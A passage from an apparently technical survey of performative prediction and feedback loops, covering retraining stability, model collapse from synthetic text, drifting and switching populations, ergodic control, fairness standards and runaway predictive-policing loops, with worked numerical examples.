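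The proof compares the deployed models with an arbitrary fixed model θ*. In round t, the operator deploys θ_t and sees a data point z_t. Let A_t be the loss of θ_t on z_t minus the loss of θ* on z_t. The no-regret property guarantees that the average of A_t over all rounds is at most regret/T. Stability instead concerns E_t, the expected value of this difference over all the data that θ_t might have produced.

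Because z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), E_t − A_t has an expected value of zero given everything that happened before, however earlier responses influenced the choice of θ_t. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum also has an expected value of zero. The average of E_t therefore has the same upper limit in expectation, regret/T. In any one run, chance can push the sum away from zero, but for bounded losses this error typically grows only with √T, so after division by T it shrinks toward zero as T grows.

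Retraining becomes a no-regret learner for strongly convex losses if the operator fits each model to all past data instead of only the latest round. In the school example, this gives the sequence 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, ... For this loss, the theorem bounds the expected stability gap after T rounds by (1 + ln T)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the bound for gradient descent shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T. The same argument covers several companies whose models affect the same people, such as rival navigation apps, if each company uses a no-regret learner.

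Deploying thousands of models may be impractical. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, mention a platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. After each deployment, their method measures the average gradient on the resulting data and uses it to rule out part of the parameter range. After enough deployments, it computes the weights of the mixture offline. For d parameters and a tolerance of τ, it needs about d·log(1/τ) deployments. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about a million for gradient descent on a convex loss. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when τ is below 1/d.

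The relaxed definition agrees with the original one where the original theory applies. If ρ is at most 1, the operator can average the parameters of the mixture that this method produces to get a single stable model. Averaging can fail without this condition. In the school example, the average of 0.49 and 0.51 is 1/2, and if the school always predicted 1/2, it would help nobody and every student would drop out.

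### What a stable mixture leaves open

The deployed model may keep changing, and its effects may keep changing even when the model nearly stops. In the school example with all past data, the predictions get ever closer to 1/2. Whenever the prediction is exactly 1/2, every student drops out, and whenever it is slightly higher, none does. The outcomes therefore swing between the two extremes in every round, however little the model changes. The school could avoid this by fixing the mixture of models and drawing one separately for each student, but then who gets help would depend on chance.

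A runaway loop can also pass the test once it reaches a limit. Suppose the video platform has b = 1.2 and s = 2, and its engineers cap predictions at 60 minutes. Retraining raises the prediction to 60, and viewers then watch for 74 minutes. The best permitted prediction for those data is still 60, so the model is performatively stable. The mixture theorem guarantees stability for arbitrary responses, but it relies on a bounded loss, which in practice usually means a limit of this kind. *The Stability of Online Algorithms* presents its result as an explanation of why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. The limit does remove the incentive to retrain, but watch time may still end up far from the level the videos would have reached on their own.

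Neither a stable mixture nor a stable model is guaranteed to have a low loss. In the school example, the mixture happens to concentrate near 1/2, which is also the performatively optimal prediction. In other loops that Farina and Perdomo cite, the stable models have the highest loss of any model when their own effect on the data is taken into account.

The theorem removes the conditions on users but still requires one on the loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a continuous, non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. The general guarantee therefore does not extend to neural networks, although some may well be stable in practice.

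Reinforcement learning raises a further problem for chatbots and recommenders that learn from whole sequences of interactions. Here the model is a policy that chooses an action in each situation, and its actions influence which situation comes next. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, constructs an environment in which every mixture of policies remains a fixed distance from stability. In this environment, a chain of states without reward leads to two final states, only one of which gives a reward. The deployed policies seldom visit some states and so provide little information about them, but an alternative policy may do better by reaching those states.

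Without assumptions about the environment, Mandal can guarantee only local stability, meaning that, to first order, no small adjustment to the policies would help. Global stability, which is equivalent to the definition for prediction, requires a limit on how much the choice of policy can change the transitions between states. Even then, a gap may remain, and it grows with the limit. Mandal proves that no algorithm can remove this gap entirely when the learner sees only the interactions that its own policies produce.

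### Weakening the feedback

Hardt keeps a single model and uses a penalty δ on large predictions, which divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ. The watch-time loop then converges from every starting point exactly when |b| < 1 + δ. With s = 2, b = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions rise from 0 to 1, 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and eventually settle at 2.5 minutes. Viewers then watch for 5 minutes, half as long as with δ = 0.5, because the platform displays the video less prominently when the prediction is lower.

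This does not contradict the hardness result, because the penalty brings the contraction ratio below 1 but the loop then settles on a model that is stable for the penalised loss rather than the original loss. In Hardt's equation, two successive updates are enough to calculate b and therefore the stable point of the original loss. For b = 1.2, however, that point is −10 minutes, which is impossible.

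Hardt argues that the ranking of the videos is the part worth keeping. If b is the same for every video, each prediction settles at the same multiple of s, namely s/(1 + δ − b). The platform then ranks videos by their own quality, even if it influences watch time far more than they do. The ranking may no longer match quality if the feedback b differs between videos. At δ = 1, a video with s = 2 and b = 0.2 settles at 1.11 minutes, while one with s = 1 and b = 1.2 settles at 1.25 and ranks higher despite its lower quality. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, but the settled predictions are then no longer proportional to the stable signal s.

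For platforms that need only a ranking, Hardt proposes a second method, normalization. After each round, the operator rescales all predictions by the same factor to keep their overall size constant. Suppose two videos have stable signals of 2 and 1, the feedback strength is 10, and the operator rescales the scores so that their squares add up to 1. If the platform starts by giving the worse video a score of 1 and the better one a score of 0, the scores after one round are 0.98 for the worse video and 0.18 for the better one. The better video overtakes the other in the seventh round, and the scores settle at a ratio of 2 to 1 in its favour. Hardt proves that the method works for any positive feedback strength, although more slowly when feedback is stronger, provided that the strength is the same for all videos and the starting scores are not exactly opposite to the stable signal.

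These results require the average outcome to be a nonzero stable signal plus a fixed multiple of the prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is enough for the log-odds to have this form. The model must be flexible enough to fit each kind of video separately, and the main results assume unlimited data. Deployment may change how often each kind of video appears, but no kind may disappear. The feedback strength may vary over time, as long as it stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin.

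A cutoff does not have this form, and in the school example the penalty achieves little. With δ = 0.5, the predicted dropout risk still alternates between 0 and 0.67. With δ = 1.5, it settles at 0.4, which is below the cutoff, so the school helps nobody and the actual dropout rate is 100%.

Anagnostides and colleagues object more generally that heavy regularization, the usual name for such penalties, may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. This can happen on the platform that promotes videos with predictions above 3 minutes. Without a penalty, predictions of 5 minutes for a promoted video and 1 minute for an unpromoted one are both stable. If δ is 1, the prediction for a promoted video falls to 2.5, the platform stops promoting it, and the prediction drops to 0.5. The same happens for any δ above 2/3. The loop then has only one equilibrium and converges to it from every start, but no video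 can stay promoted, even if viewers like it a lot.

### Training on model-generated text

A similar loop forms when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. The usual worry is model collapse, a loss of quality over successive generations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable if the training data are entirely synthetic.

Hardt treats real text as the stable signal. In each round, a share λ of the training text comes from the current model P_t, and the rest comes from a fixed source of real text, P*. Each symbol stands for the probabilities of the next word, or piece of a word, in a given context. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the new model reproduces the mixture exactly, so

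P_{t+1} − P* = λ(P_t − P*).

The share λ plays the role of b. Since a share cannot exceed 1, the error cannot grow, and any constant, nonzero share of real text eventually brings the model to P*. The error falls below a tenth of its initial value in 22 rounds if 90% of the text is synthetic, and in 230 rounds if 99% is. The model still reaches P* if the share of real text shrinks over time, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If the share starts at one half and halves every round, about 29% of the initial error remains permanently.

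If developers keep all earlier training text, the error shrinks much more slowly, because the first model's errors stay in the pool. If a tenth of the text they add each round is real, the error shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth of its starting size would take on the order of ten billion rounds. If half of the added text is real, it would take on the order of a hundred.

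With no real text at all, λ is 1 and Hardt's model never changes. It does not collapse, because the equation leaves out the main cause of collapse, which is that each generation learns from a finite sample. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses this case for data that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each new model estimates the spread of the data from the previous model's output, which already contains estimation errors. After T generations, the expected distance from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

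1 − exp(−T²·d/(128πn)),

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n the smallest sample size. With 100 dimensions and samples of 10,000, this lower limit is 0.22 after 100 generations and 0.63 after 200. Larger samples only delay the collapse, but according to the same work, keeping even 1% real data changes the picture qualitatively.

Other results suggest that a small amount of real data may not be enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* cites a proof that stability depends on a sufficiently high share of real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result known as strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. These results probably differ from Hardt's because the synthetic text in Hardt's loop improves each round as the model writing it improves. If the synthetic text instead comes from a fixed, flawed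 source, its errors stay in the training data however much text the developer collects. Hardt's result also requires a supply of real text that no model has influenced, which becomes harder to secure as people publish text they wrote with chatbots.

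## What does a guarantee promise when the population is also changing by itself?

The convergence theorem by Perdomo and colleagues assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. If viewers' tastes change for reasons other than the model, the stable point that retraining is meant to reach moves. A guarantee can then only be weaker, for instance that the model stays near the moving stable point or that the loop's starting state eventually stops affecting it.

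### A stable point that moves

In the mixture model by Lee and Zrnic, a share α_t of the data in round t comes from an outside distribution P_t, and the rest responds to the model. Each round has its own stable point θ*_t, the model that retraining would eventually reach if that round's conditions lasted forever. One round of full retraining moves the model towards it:

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*_t‖ ≤ (1 − α_t)·ρ·‖θ_t − θ*_t‖.

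The contraction ratio ρ is multiplied by 1 − α_t because only that share of the data responds to the model. Let α_min be the smallest outside share in any round, and let q = (1 − α_min)·ρ. Lee and Zrnic require q < 1, so ε must be below γ/((1 − α_min)β). A loop with ρ = 1.2 fails the original condition, but if at least a quarter of its data always comes from outside, q is at most 0.9 and the loop meets the relaxed condition.

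By the time the operator deploys the new model, however, the stable point has moved on to θ*_{t+1}. The total distance that it travels is the path length. Lee and Zrnic measure how well a loop keeps up by its stability regret. For each round, they take the loss of the deployed model on the data it produces, subtract the loss of that round's stable model on the data it would have produced, and add up the differences. They prove that

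stability regret ≤ L/(1 − q) · (‖θ_1 − θ*_1‖ + path length),

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters once the model's own effect on the data is counted.

If the stable point settles and the path length stays finite, the bound also stays finite and the average excess loss per round shrinks to zero. If the stable point moves the same distance every round, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which allows a permanent excess loss. The regret can also be negative, because a stable model is not always the best one.

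Tracking the performatively optimal model is harder. In one of Lee and Zrnic's methods, the operator shows two slightly different models to two halves of the population each round and compares the losses. Even if the loss is convex after accounting for the model's effect on the population, the regret bound after T rounds is proportional to √T(1 + P), where P is the total distance the optimal model moves over those rounds. Average regret is therefore guaranteed to vanish only if P grows more slowly than √T.

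### Does outside influence help?

Lee and Zrnic also bound how far the stable point can move in one round:

‖θ*_{t+1} − θ*_t‖ ≤ (β/γ) / (1 − (1 − α_t)ρ) · (α_t·W(P_t, P_{t+1}) + C·|α_{t+1} − α_t|).

W is the Wasserstein distance, and C limits how different the outside data are from the data that respond to the model. The stable point can therefore move when the two groups' shares change, for example because more viewers arrive through a search engine, even if neither group changes its behaviour.

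Lee and Zrnic describe a trade-off in which a larger outside share relaxes the condition on users but can make the target move more. They illustrate it by simulating a lender with credit data on 30,000 people. Some applicants adjust their features to the model by a formula, while the outside group does not react to it. When the outside group's average features jumped at random every round, regret was lower if that group's share shrank faster. When those features stayed fixed, the order reversed, and the lender did best if all the data came from outside. Like the earlier credit simulation, this one is not evidence about real borrowers.

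In the watch-time example, the trade exists only if the feedback strength b is below 1. Suppose a share α of viewing comes from people who ignore the recommendations and watch p minutes on average. The feedback strength falls from b to (1 − α)b, and each extra minute of p moves the stable point by α/(1 − (1 − α)b) minutes. With b = 0.5, the stable point moves 0.4 minutes if a quarter of viewing comes from these people and 0.67 if half does, so it moves more, as Lee and Zrnic describe. With b = 1.2, it moves 2.5 minutes at a quarter and 1.25 at a half. When the loop would be unstable on its own, more outside viewing weakens the feedback and also makes the stable point move less.

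### How far behind the model runs

Suppose that the stable signal s rises by 0.1 minutes every round because viewers are gradually spending more time online. The stable point s/(1 − b) then rises by 0.1/(1 − b) per round. Retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the current stable point by b, and then the stable point moves again, so

lag(t+1) = b·lag(t) + 0.1/(1 − b).

The lag settles at 0.1/(1 − b)².

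| Feedback strength b | Stable point rises per round (minutes) | Lag behind it (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 40 |

All five loops satisfy the theorem, but the ones with strong feedback track their targets badly. At b = 0.9, the prediction is ten rounds behind its target. If s stopped rising, predicted watch time would still climb by another 10 minutes, and an analyst would find no current event that explained the growth.

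The operator also cannot infer the lag from the prediction error. Actual watch time under one model becomes the next prediction, so the error equals the rise per round, which is one minute at b = 0.9. The lag builds gradually, so a loop that starts at its stable point is 4.1 minutes behind after five rounds and 9 minutes behind after 22.

These figures assume that the platform sees exact averages. An operator who updates the model from individual data points also has to deal with random noise. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, analysed stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size η. Ignoring constants, the expected squared distance from the moving target after t steps is at most

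(1 − γη)^t · (initial squared distance) + ησ²/γ + (Δ/(γη))²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and Δ is how far the target typically moves per step. The first term dies out. Larger steps increase the second term because the model follows the noise, and smaller steps increase the third because the model cannot keep up. With γ and σ at 1 and Δ at 0.01, the best step size is about 0.06. It leaves a squared error of about 0.09, so the model is typically 0.3 away from a target that moves 0.01 per step.

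Cutler and colleagues extend these bounds to data that also respond to the model, with the moving stable point as the target. They point out that a bound on the expected error is meaningful only if the operator could run the whole process many times. A platform runs its loop once, against changes that will not repeat, so they also prove a bound that holds in a single run with a chosen probability. For a probability of 99%, the bound on the squared error is about 4.6 times as large, again ignoring constants.

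### Populations that change in cycles

The mixture model allows the outside data to change but keeps the response to the model fixed. Hardt lets both vary, so that the watch-time equation becomes

f(t+1) = s_t + b_t·f(t).

If |b_t| stays below some q < 1 in every round, the predictions of two platforms facing the same viewers will converge to each other, differing after t rounds by at most qᵗ times their initial difference. This holds even if s_t and b_t never settle, in which case the predictions may never settle either. If s_t and b_t do settle, the predictions converge to the stable point for the final values of s_t and b_t. If s_t and b_t repeat in a cycle, the predictions approach a single cycle wherever they start.

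Predictions can follow that cycle and still be poor. Suppose b is 0.5 and the platform retrains twice a week, once on weekday data with s = 1 and once on weekend data with s = 3. Predictions would settle at 2 minutes if every day were a weekday and at 6 if every day were a weekend. Instead, they end up alternating between 3.33 and 4.67 minutes. The model fitted to weekend data predicts 4.67 minutes for weekdays, when people watch for 3.33, and the model fitted to weekday data predicts 3.33 minutes for weekends, when people watch for 4.67. A platform that always predicted 4 minutes would be off by 1 minute each time instead of 1.33. The loop satisfies every condition of Hardt's theorem, yet the platform would do better to stop retraining or to give the model the day of the week as an input.

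### Switching between populations that are each stable

A loop can settle with either of two populations alone, yet its predictions can grow without limit when the populations alternate. Suppose a platform predicts watch time for comedy and for music, using each round's watch time as the next round's prediction. Everyone watches at least 2 minutes of each. In population A, each minute predicted for music adds 2 minutes of comedy viewing. In population B, each minute predicted for comedy adds 2 minutes of music viewing. Starting from predictions of zero, the loop settles within two rounds with population A alone, at 2 minutes of music and 6 of comedy. With population B alone, it settles just as quickly at 6 minutes of music and 2 of comedy. But if A and B alternate every round, the higher of the two predictions goes 2, 6, 14, 30, 62 and keeps growing.

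Population A turns any error about music into an error about comedy twice as large. The comedy error would vanish in the next round if A stayed, but population B replaces A and turns the comedy error back into a music error, doubling it again. With rows separated by semicolons, the matrices that act on the errors are (0 2; 0 0) for A and (0 0; 2 0) for B. Both have a spectral radius of 0, so errors die out if the same matrix acts repeatedly, but alternating the two multiplies the error by 4 every two rounds.

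Under Hardt's conditions, if the feedback matrix never changes, retraining converges from every starting point if and only if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. If the matrix changes, Hardt's guarantee requires its operator norm, the largest factor by which one round can multiply the size of an error, to stay within a single limit below 1 in every round. The norm is 2 for both populations here, so neither meets this requirement.

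The contraction ratio ρ of Perdomo and colleagues also limits how much errors can grow in a single round, so if ρ is below 1 for both populations, switching between them cannot make errors grow. Seeing the loop settle with each population does not give an operator this guarantee. The guarantee also requires measuring errors in the same way for both populations. For example, population A shrinks the total error by at least a third every round if errors about music count three times as much as errors about comedy, but population B does so only if errors about comedy count three times as much as errors about music.

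### What undecidability rules out

If populations can switch in any order, stability depends on the joint spectral radius, the highest long-run growth per round that any order can produce. Ninite and Jungers (2026), in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates*, explain that a system is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when this number is below 1. It is 2 in the comedy and music example, so that system is not stable under arbitrary switching.

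No general test exists for the borderline. *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of matrices with rational entries, whether all their products stay bounded. No algorithm can always determine whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1, either. This is a stronger obstacle than the hardness of finding stable models, because more computing time would not remove it.

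Blondel and Tsitsiklis start their proof from a machine that moves at random between a finite number of states, where a controller chooses among several sets of transition probabilities at each step. It is undecidable whether some sequence of choices brings the machine into a target set of states with a probability above a threshold λ. They add a matrix that restarts the machine whenever it reaches the target set and multiplies the probability by 1/λ. The matrix products then grow without limit if some sequence exceeds the threshold, because it can be repeated after each restart, and stay bounded otherwise. A general test for boundedness would therefore solve the undecidable problem. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) extends the result on the joint spectral radius to two matrices with only positive entries, so it applies even if predictions only ever raise viewing.

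The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every pair, but many individual pairs are easy to decide. Multiplying the comedy and music matrices once shows that they diverge. Upper and lower bounds computed from longer and longer products can approximate the joint spectral radius to any accuracy. If the true value is 0.9 or 1.1, these bounds eventually give the answer, though this may take a very long time. Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether an algorithm can always determine that the value is strictly below 1, which is the condition for errors to die out. If the switching follows a known cycle, as with weekdays and weekends, checking the product of the matrices over one cycle is enough.

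For many systems, an operator who knows the matrices can compute a stability certificate. Ninite and Jungers use a graph in which every possible switching sequence corresponds to a path. Each node has its own measure of error size, and an optimization program searches for measures under which no edge multiplies the error by more than a common factor. That factor is an upper limit on the joint spectral radius, so a value below 1 proves stability under every switching order. If the limit is too loose, their algorithm splits the nodes responsible and tries again. It outperformed earlier methods on all the difficult cases they tested.

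Simulating many repeating patterns is less reliable. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov proved in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable* that some pairs of 2×2 matrices converge to zero under every repeating pattern but not under some pattern that never repeats. According to *A Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for Bebutov shifts and applications to switched systems* (2026), this is possible because no finite product attains the joint spectral radius. Such pairs lie exactly on the borderline, where the joint spectral radius is 1. If it is above 1, some repeating pattern diverges, but that pattern may be too long to simulate.

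Switching can also come from within the system. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also consider a system that uses one matrix when a weighted sum of its variables is at least zero and another when the sum is negative. It is undecidable here too whether every trajectory stays bounded. A platform that changes its display rules when its predictions cross a cutoff has the same structure.

An operator will probably run into a more basic problem first. All these methods assume the matrices are known, but a platform has only estimates of how its viewers respond, and it may not yet have encountered every population that will use it.

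### Populations that respond slowly or remember

A population may also keep changing because it is still reacting to earlier models. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the new data depend on both the current model and the previous round's data. They assume that a unit of change in either one moves the new data by at most ε. Retraining then converges to a stable pair, a model and a distribution that reproduce each other, if

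ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

In the watch-time example, β and γ are equal, so ε must be below 1/2 instead of 1. Brown and colleagues show with a counterexample that the stricter limit is necessary. In terms of watch time, suppose viewers form a habit, and each minute watched in the last round adds h minutes in this one:

watch time(t) = s + h·watch time(t−1) + b·f(t).

Retraining sets the prediction to the last round's watch time, so habit and feedback have a combined strength of h + b. If both are 0.6, the total is 1.2 and viewing grows without limit. An experiment that changed the predictions for one round and measured the immediate effect would correctly give b = 0.6, but the platform might wrongly conclude from this that the loop is stable.

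Slow responses can instead make the loop take longer to settle or to show that it is unstable. Suppose that only a share r of viewers adjusts to the current model in each round, while the rest behave as before. Retraining every round then multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − r(1 − b). If b is 0.5 and a tenth of viewers adjust per round, this factor is 0.95, and the distance takes 90 rounds to fall below 1%, compared with 7 if all viewers adjust every round. If b is 1.2, the factor is 1.02. The distance still grows, but it takes 35 rounds to double, so a short trial could easily miss the growth.

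Slow responses can even stabilise a loop with self-defeating predictions. With s = 2 and b = −1, as in the crowded-route example, full responses make the predictions alternate between 0 and 2 forever. If half the drivers adjust per round and the service retrains every round, the predictions go straight to 1 and stay there. If the service instead waits for every driver to adjust before it retrains, the predictions alternate again. The original theorem assumes that the service waits for a complete response, but waiting isn't always the safer policy.

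Brown and colleagues also prove that this kind of waiting converges under conditions similar to those for immediate retraining, although the guaranteed convergence takes more rounds. They simulated three groups of loan applicants, which responded respectively to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Retraining every round converged sooner in elapsed time, but retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings at the two lower response strengths, 1 and 25. At those strengths, both methods reached high accuracy long before the model settled. At strength 25, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds under both methods. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the loop has settled or that it treats groups fairly while settling.

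### A guarantee without assumptions about the population

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its result on no-regret learners to settings that combine drift, switching and memory. The data in each round may depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models and may also change for outside reasons. If the loss is bounded, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss than the deployed models on the data that actually appeared.

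This is a weak standard in a changing population, because every fixed model may be bad. Suppose predictions have no effect on viewers and s rises by 0.1 minutes in each of 100 rounds. An operator who retrains on all past data predicts the average of everything seen so far and falls further behind every round. The average squared error is about 8.5, compared with 8.3 for the best fixed prediction, so the operator comes close to meeting the standard. Retraining on the latest round alone would have given an error of 0.01.

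## Can the totals look steady while individual users drift apart?

Totals can look steady while individual users drift apart. Suppose the video platform with the 3-minute promotion cutoff, where promotion raises watch time from 1 minute to 5, now predicts watch time separately for each of 1,000 viewers. If it first predicts 4 minutes for half the viewers and 2 for the other half, the first half will watch for 5 minutes in every round and the second half for 1, so the average will always be 3. If the platform had swapped the first predictions, the other 500 viewers would be the heavy users, and the average would be the same.

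Nothing about the viewers themselves explains who became a heavy user. Each viewer's long-run watch time depends entirely on an arbitrary first guess, but the loop would look steady to an operator who tracks only the average. Ergodicity fails for individual viewers even though it holds for the average.

### Ergodicity with many users

In *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018) study loops in which a central authority broadcasts a signal, such as a price, and many users respond at random. The authority observes only the users' total use of some resource. The loop is predictable if each user's average use converges to a value that does not depend on how the loop started. Fioravanti and colleagues argue that without this property, a provider cannot promise an individual a certain level of service in a contract.

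One way to analyse a closed loop of users and a controller is to combine the states of all users with the controller's memory into one large state, which changes at random from round to round. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over these states that another round leaves unchanged. If there is only one, and the loop approaches it from every starting state, long-run averages don't depend on where the loop started. If there are several, a user's average may depend on which one the loop approaches.

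The ergodic watch-time loop from earlier, with b = 0.5 and a stable signal that jumps between 1 and 3 minutes, has a unique invariant measure, which spreads the prediction evenly between 2 and 6 minutes. Each round replaces the prediction f with either f/2 + 1 or f/2 + 3, with equal probability. Both rules halve the distance between any two predictions. Mathematicians call such a process an iterated function system.

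Not every rule has to shrink distances. Fioravanti and colleagues rely on a theorem from 1988 by Barnsley and colleagues, which requires only contraction on average:

p₁·log r₁ + p₂·log r₂ + … < 0,

where r_j is the factor by which rule j multiplies the distance between two states and p_j is the probability of that rule. The sum must stay below some fixed negative number for every pair of states. If b is 0.5 or 1.2 with equal probability, two typical rounds multiply distances by 0.6, so the loop qualifies even though half its rounds push predictions apart. Hardt's guarantee for changing feedback, by contrast, requires b to be below 1 in every round.

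The weaker condition also guarantees less. If b is 0.5 or 1.8, two typical rounds, one with each value, multiply distances by 0.9, and the distribution of predictions still settles. But the expected prediction grows by more than 15% per round, because rare runs of high feedback produce very large values. A unique invariant measure therefore doesn't guarantee a finite average unless something else limits the predictions.

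The theorem also requires every rule to keep some minimum probability in every state. The platform with the cutoff violates this because a viewer with a prediction of 1 minute has no chance of a promotion. Suppose the platform makes a random exception for 1% of viewers in each round, promoting to those below the cutoff and not to those above it. Every viewer's long-run average is then 3 minutes, but the expected gap between the two halves shrinks by only 2% per round, so it takes 34 rounds to halve. Ergodicity doesn't limit how long this convergence takes, so the first guess can still affect users of an ergodic loop for years.

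### A controller that never forgets its start

Integral action is a common way to hold a total on target. The controller adjusts its signal only while there is an error. This removes lasting errors, but the controller's memory is a running sum, and nothing makes its initial value fade.

Fioravanti and colleagues prove that this can destroy ergodicity even when the users behave very simply. Their theorem covers users who choose among a finite number of actions, with probabilities that vary continuously with the signal, and a controller that receives a moving average of the total. The proof uses the fact that the errors can then take only a limited set of values. For example, if every error is a multiple of 0.5, a controller whose memory starts at 0 can only hold multiples of 0.5, while one whose memory starts at 0.2 can only hold 0.2 plus a multiple of 0.5. The two memories stay at least 0.2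 apart, so the effect of the starting value never disappears. The argument works whenever all the constants are rational numbers, as they are on a digital computer.

Their example has ten users, who are each either active or inactive, and a target of five active users. The signal follows the rule

signal(t) = signal(t−1) + 0.1·[error(t) + 4·error(t−1)],

where the error is the difference between the target and the average of the last two totals. The first five users are likely to be active only when the signal is above 5, and the others only when it is below 1.

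| Signal | Users 1–5 active | Users 6–10 active | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above 5 | 97% of the time | 3% | 5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Well below 1 | 2% | 98% | 5 |

The controller quickly leaves the middle range because the total there is far too low. Both other ranges meet the target on average, so the controller can settle in either. In 2,000 simulated runs, the average number of active users stayed on target, but after 1,000 steps user 1's activity still depended completely on whether the controller's memory had started at 50 or −50.

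The theorem shows that the starting conditions have some permanent effect, but not that the effect is large for any user. The evidence for a large difference between users comes from the simulation. Under the example's equations, the signal moves at random while the total is on target, so after many more steps it could leave one range and end up in the other. The inequality in the example may therefore not be permanent, but it could still keep a user at a 2% share for an extremely long time.

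To remedy this, Fioravanti and colleagues replaced the controller's running sum with one that keeps 99% of its value at each step, so the effect of its starting value halves every 69 steps. The outcome no longer depended on the starting conditions, but the total no longer quite reached the target. More generally, they proved that the loop has a unique invariant measure if the controller and the filter are both stable, the users' own states contract, and every response keeps a minimum probability whatever the signal. For users with a finite set of actions, a condition on the possible transitions between states replaces the contraction requirement.

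Integral control is standard engineering practice, and some of the paper's authors had used it to regulate the emissions of a fleet of hybrid cars. A platform that adjusts promotion until total viewing meets a quarterly target would have a similar structure.

### Equal treatment and equal impact

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, use predictability as a standard of fairness. They apply two ideas from civil-rights law at different time scales. Equal treatment applies to a single pass through the loop and requires the system to give everyone the same information and get the same response. Equal impact applies to the long run and requires each user's average outcome to converge to the same value for everyone, regardless of initial conditions. Both definitions also have a version that compares only people who share an attribute the law does not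 protect, such as income.

Equal impact is a stronger condition than ergodicity. With the forgetful controller, each user's share doesn't depend on the starting conditions, but users who respond differently to the signal can still end up with different shares.

The two standards can conflict. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. This rule treats everyone alike, but people with low incomes default on so large a loan more often, and after one default the lender never lends to them again. If the lender instead offers three times each applicant's salary, it treats applicants differently, but those with low incomes may be able to repay, build a credit history and do as well as others in the long run.

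Zhou and colleagues simulated a lender of the second kind over the years 2002 to 2020. Each of five trials had 1,000 households, with racial shares and incomes drawn from US Census data. The lender offers mortgages of 3.5 times income and approves everyone for the first two years. After that, it refits a logistic regression every year on whether each household's income exceeds $15,000 and how often the household has defaulted. A formula sets each household's chance of repaying. A household with an income of $50,000 almost always repays, one with $15,000 repays 90% of the time, and one with less than about $10,800 never repays. Average default rates fell to a similar level for all three racial groups and for individual households.

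This is weak evidence that such a lender would achieve equal impact. The simulation draws a new income for every household each year, so a household that cannot repay one year can often repay the next. The effect of past conditions fades partly because of these new draws, whereas actual poverty lasts longer. Default rates also don't measure who gets a loan. On the paper's example scorecard, a household with an income of at most $15,000 scores no more than 0 even with a perfect record, which is below the 0.4 cutoff for approval. A lender can make default rates more equal by refusing the people most likely to default. Nineteen yearly steps also cannot establish a long-run limit, and Zhou and colleagues do not prove one for this lender.

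### Patrols that follow their own records

In an earlier and better-known model, the total stays fixed while more and more of it goes to one side. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) describes a police department that sends its patrol to one of two districts each day, based on where it has recorded crime before. The paper models the records as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. The department draws a ball at random, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

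If patrols are equally likely to discover a crime in either district, early luck determines how patrols are eventually divided. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, district A's share of patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the discovery rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets almost all the patrols. Let p be A's share of the balls, and suppose that patrols discover a crime on 60% of days in A and 50% of days in B. The urn then gains an average of 0.6p balls per day for A and 0.5(1 − p) for B. In proportion to their number, A's balls increase faster on average, so p approaches 1, although A has only slightly more crime to discover.

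The process is slow because the two discovery rates are so close. The number of B's balls grows roughly as the number of A's balls to the power 5/6, so A's count must grow a millionfold for the ratio of B to A to fall tenfold. If A's discovery rate were twice B's, a hundredfold increase would be enough. A department might therefore see a lasting imbalance but never the extreme that the theorem predicts.

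The proposed correction discounts discoveries from the district that gets more patrols. After discovering a crime in A, the department adds a ball only with probability 1 − p, and after a discovery in B, only with probability p. The average gains are 0.6p(1 − p) for A and 0.5p(1 − p) for B, so the urn gains balls in the ratio of the discovery rates, and A's share settles at 6/11, or about 55%. Crime reports from residents also weaken the runaway effect, but Ensign and colleagues found that they cannot remove it without a correction.

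### Recommenders that pull opinions apart

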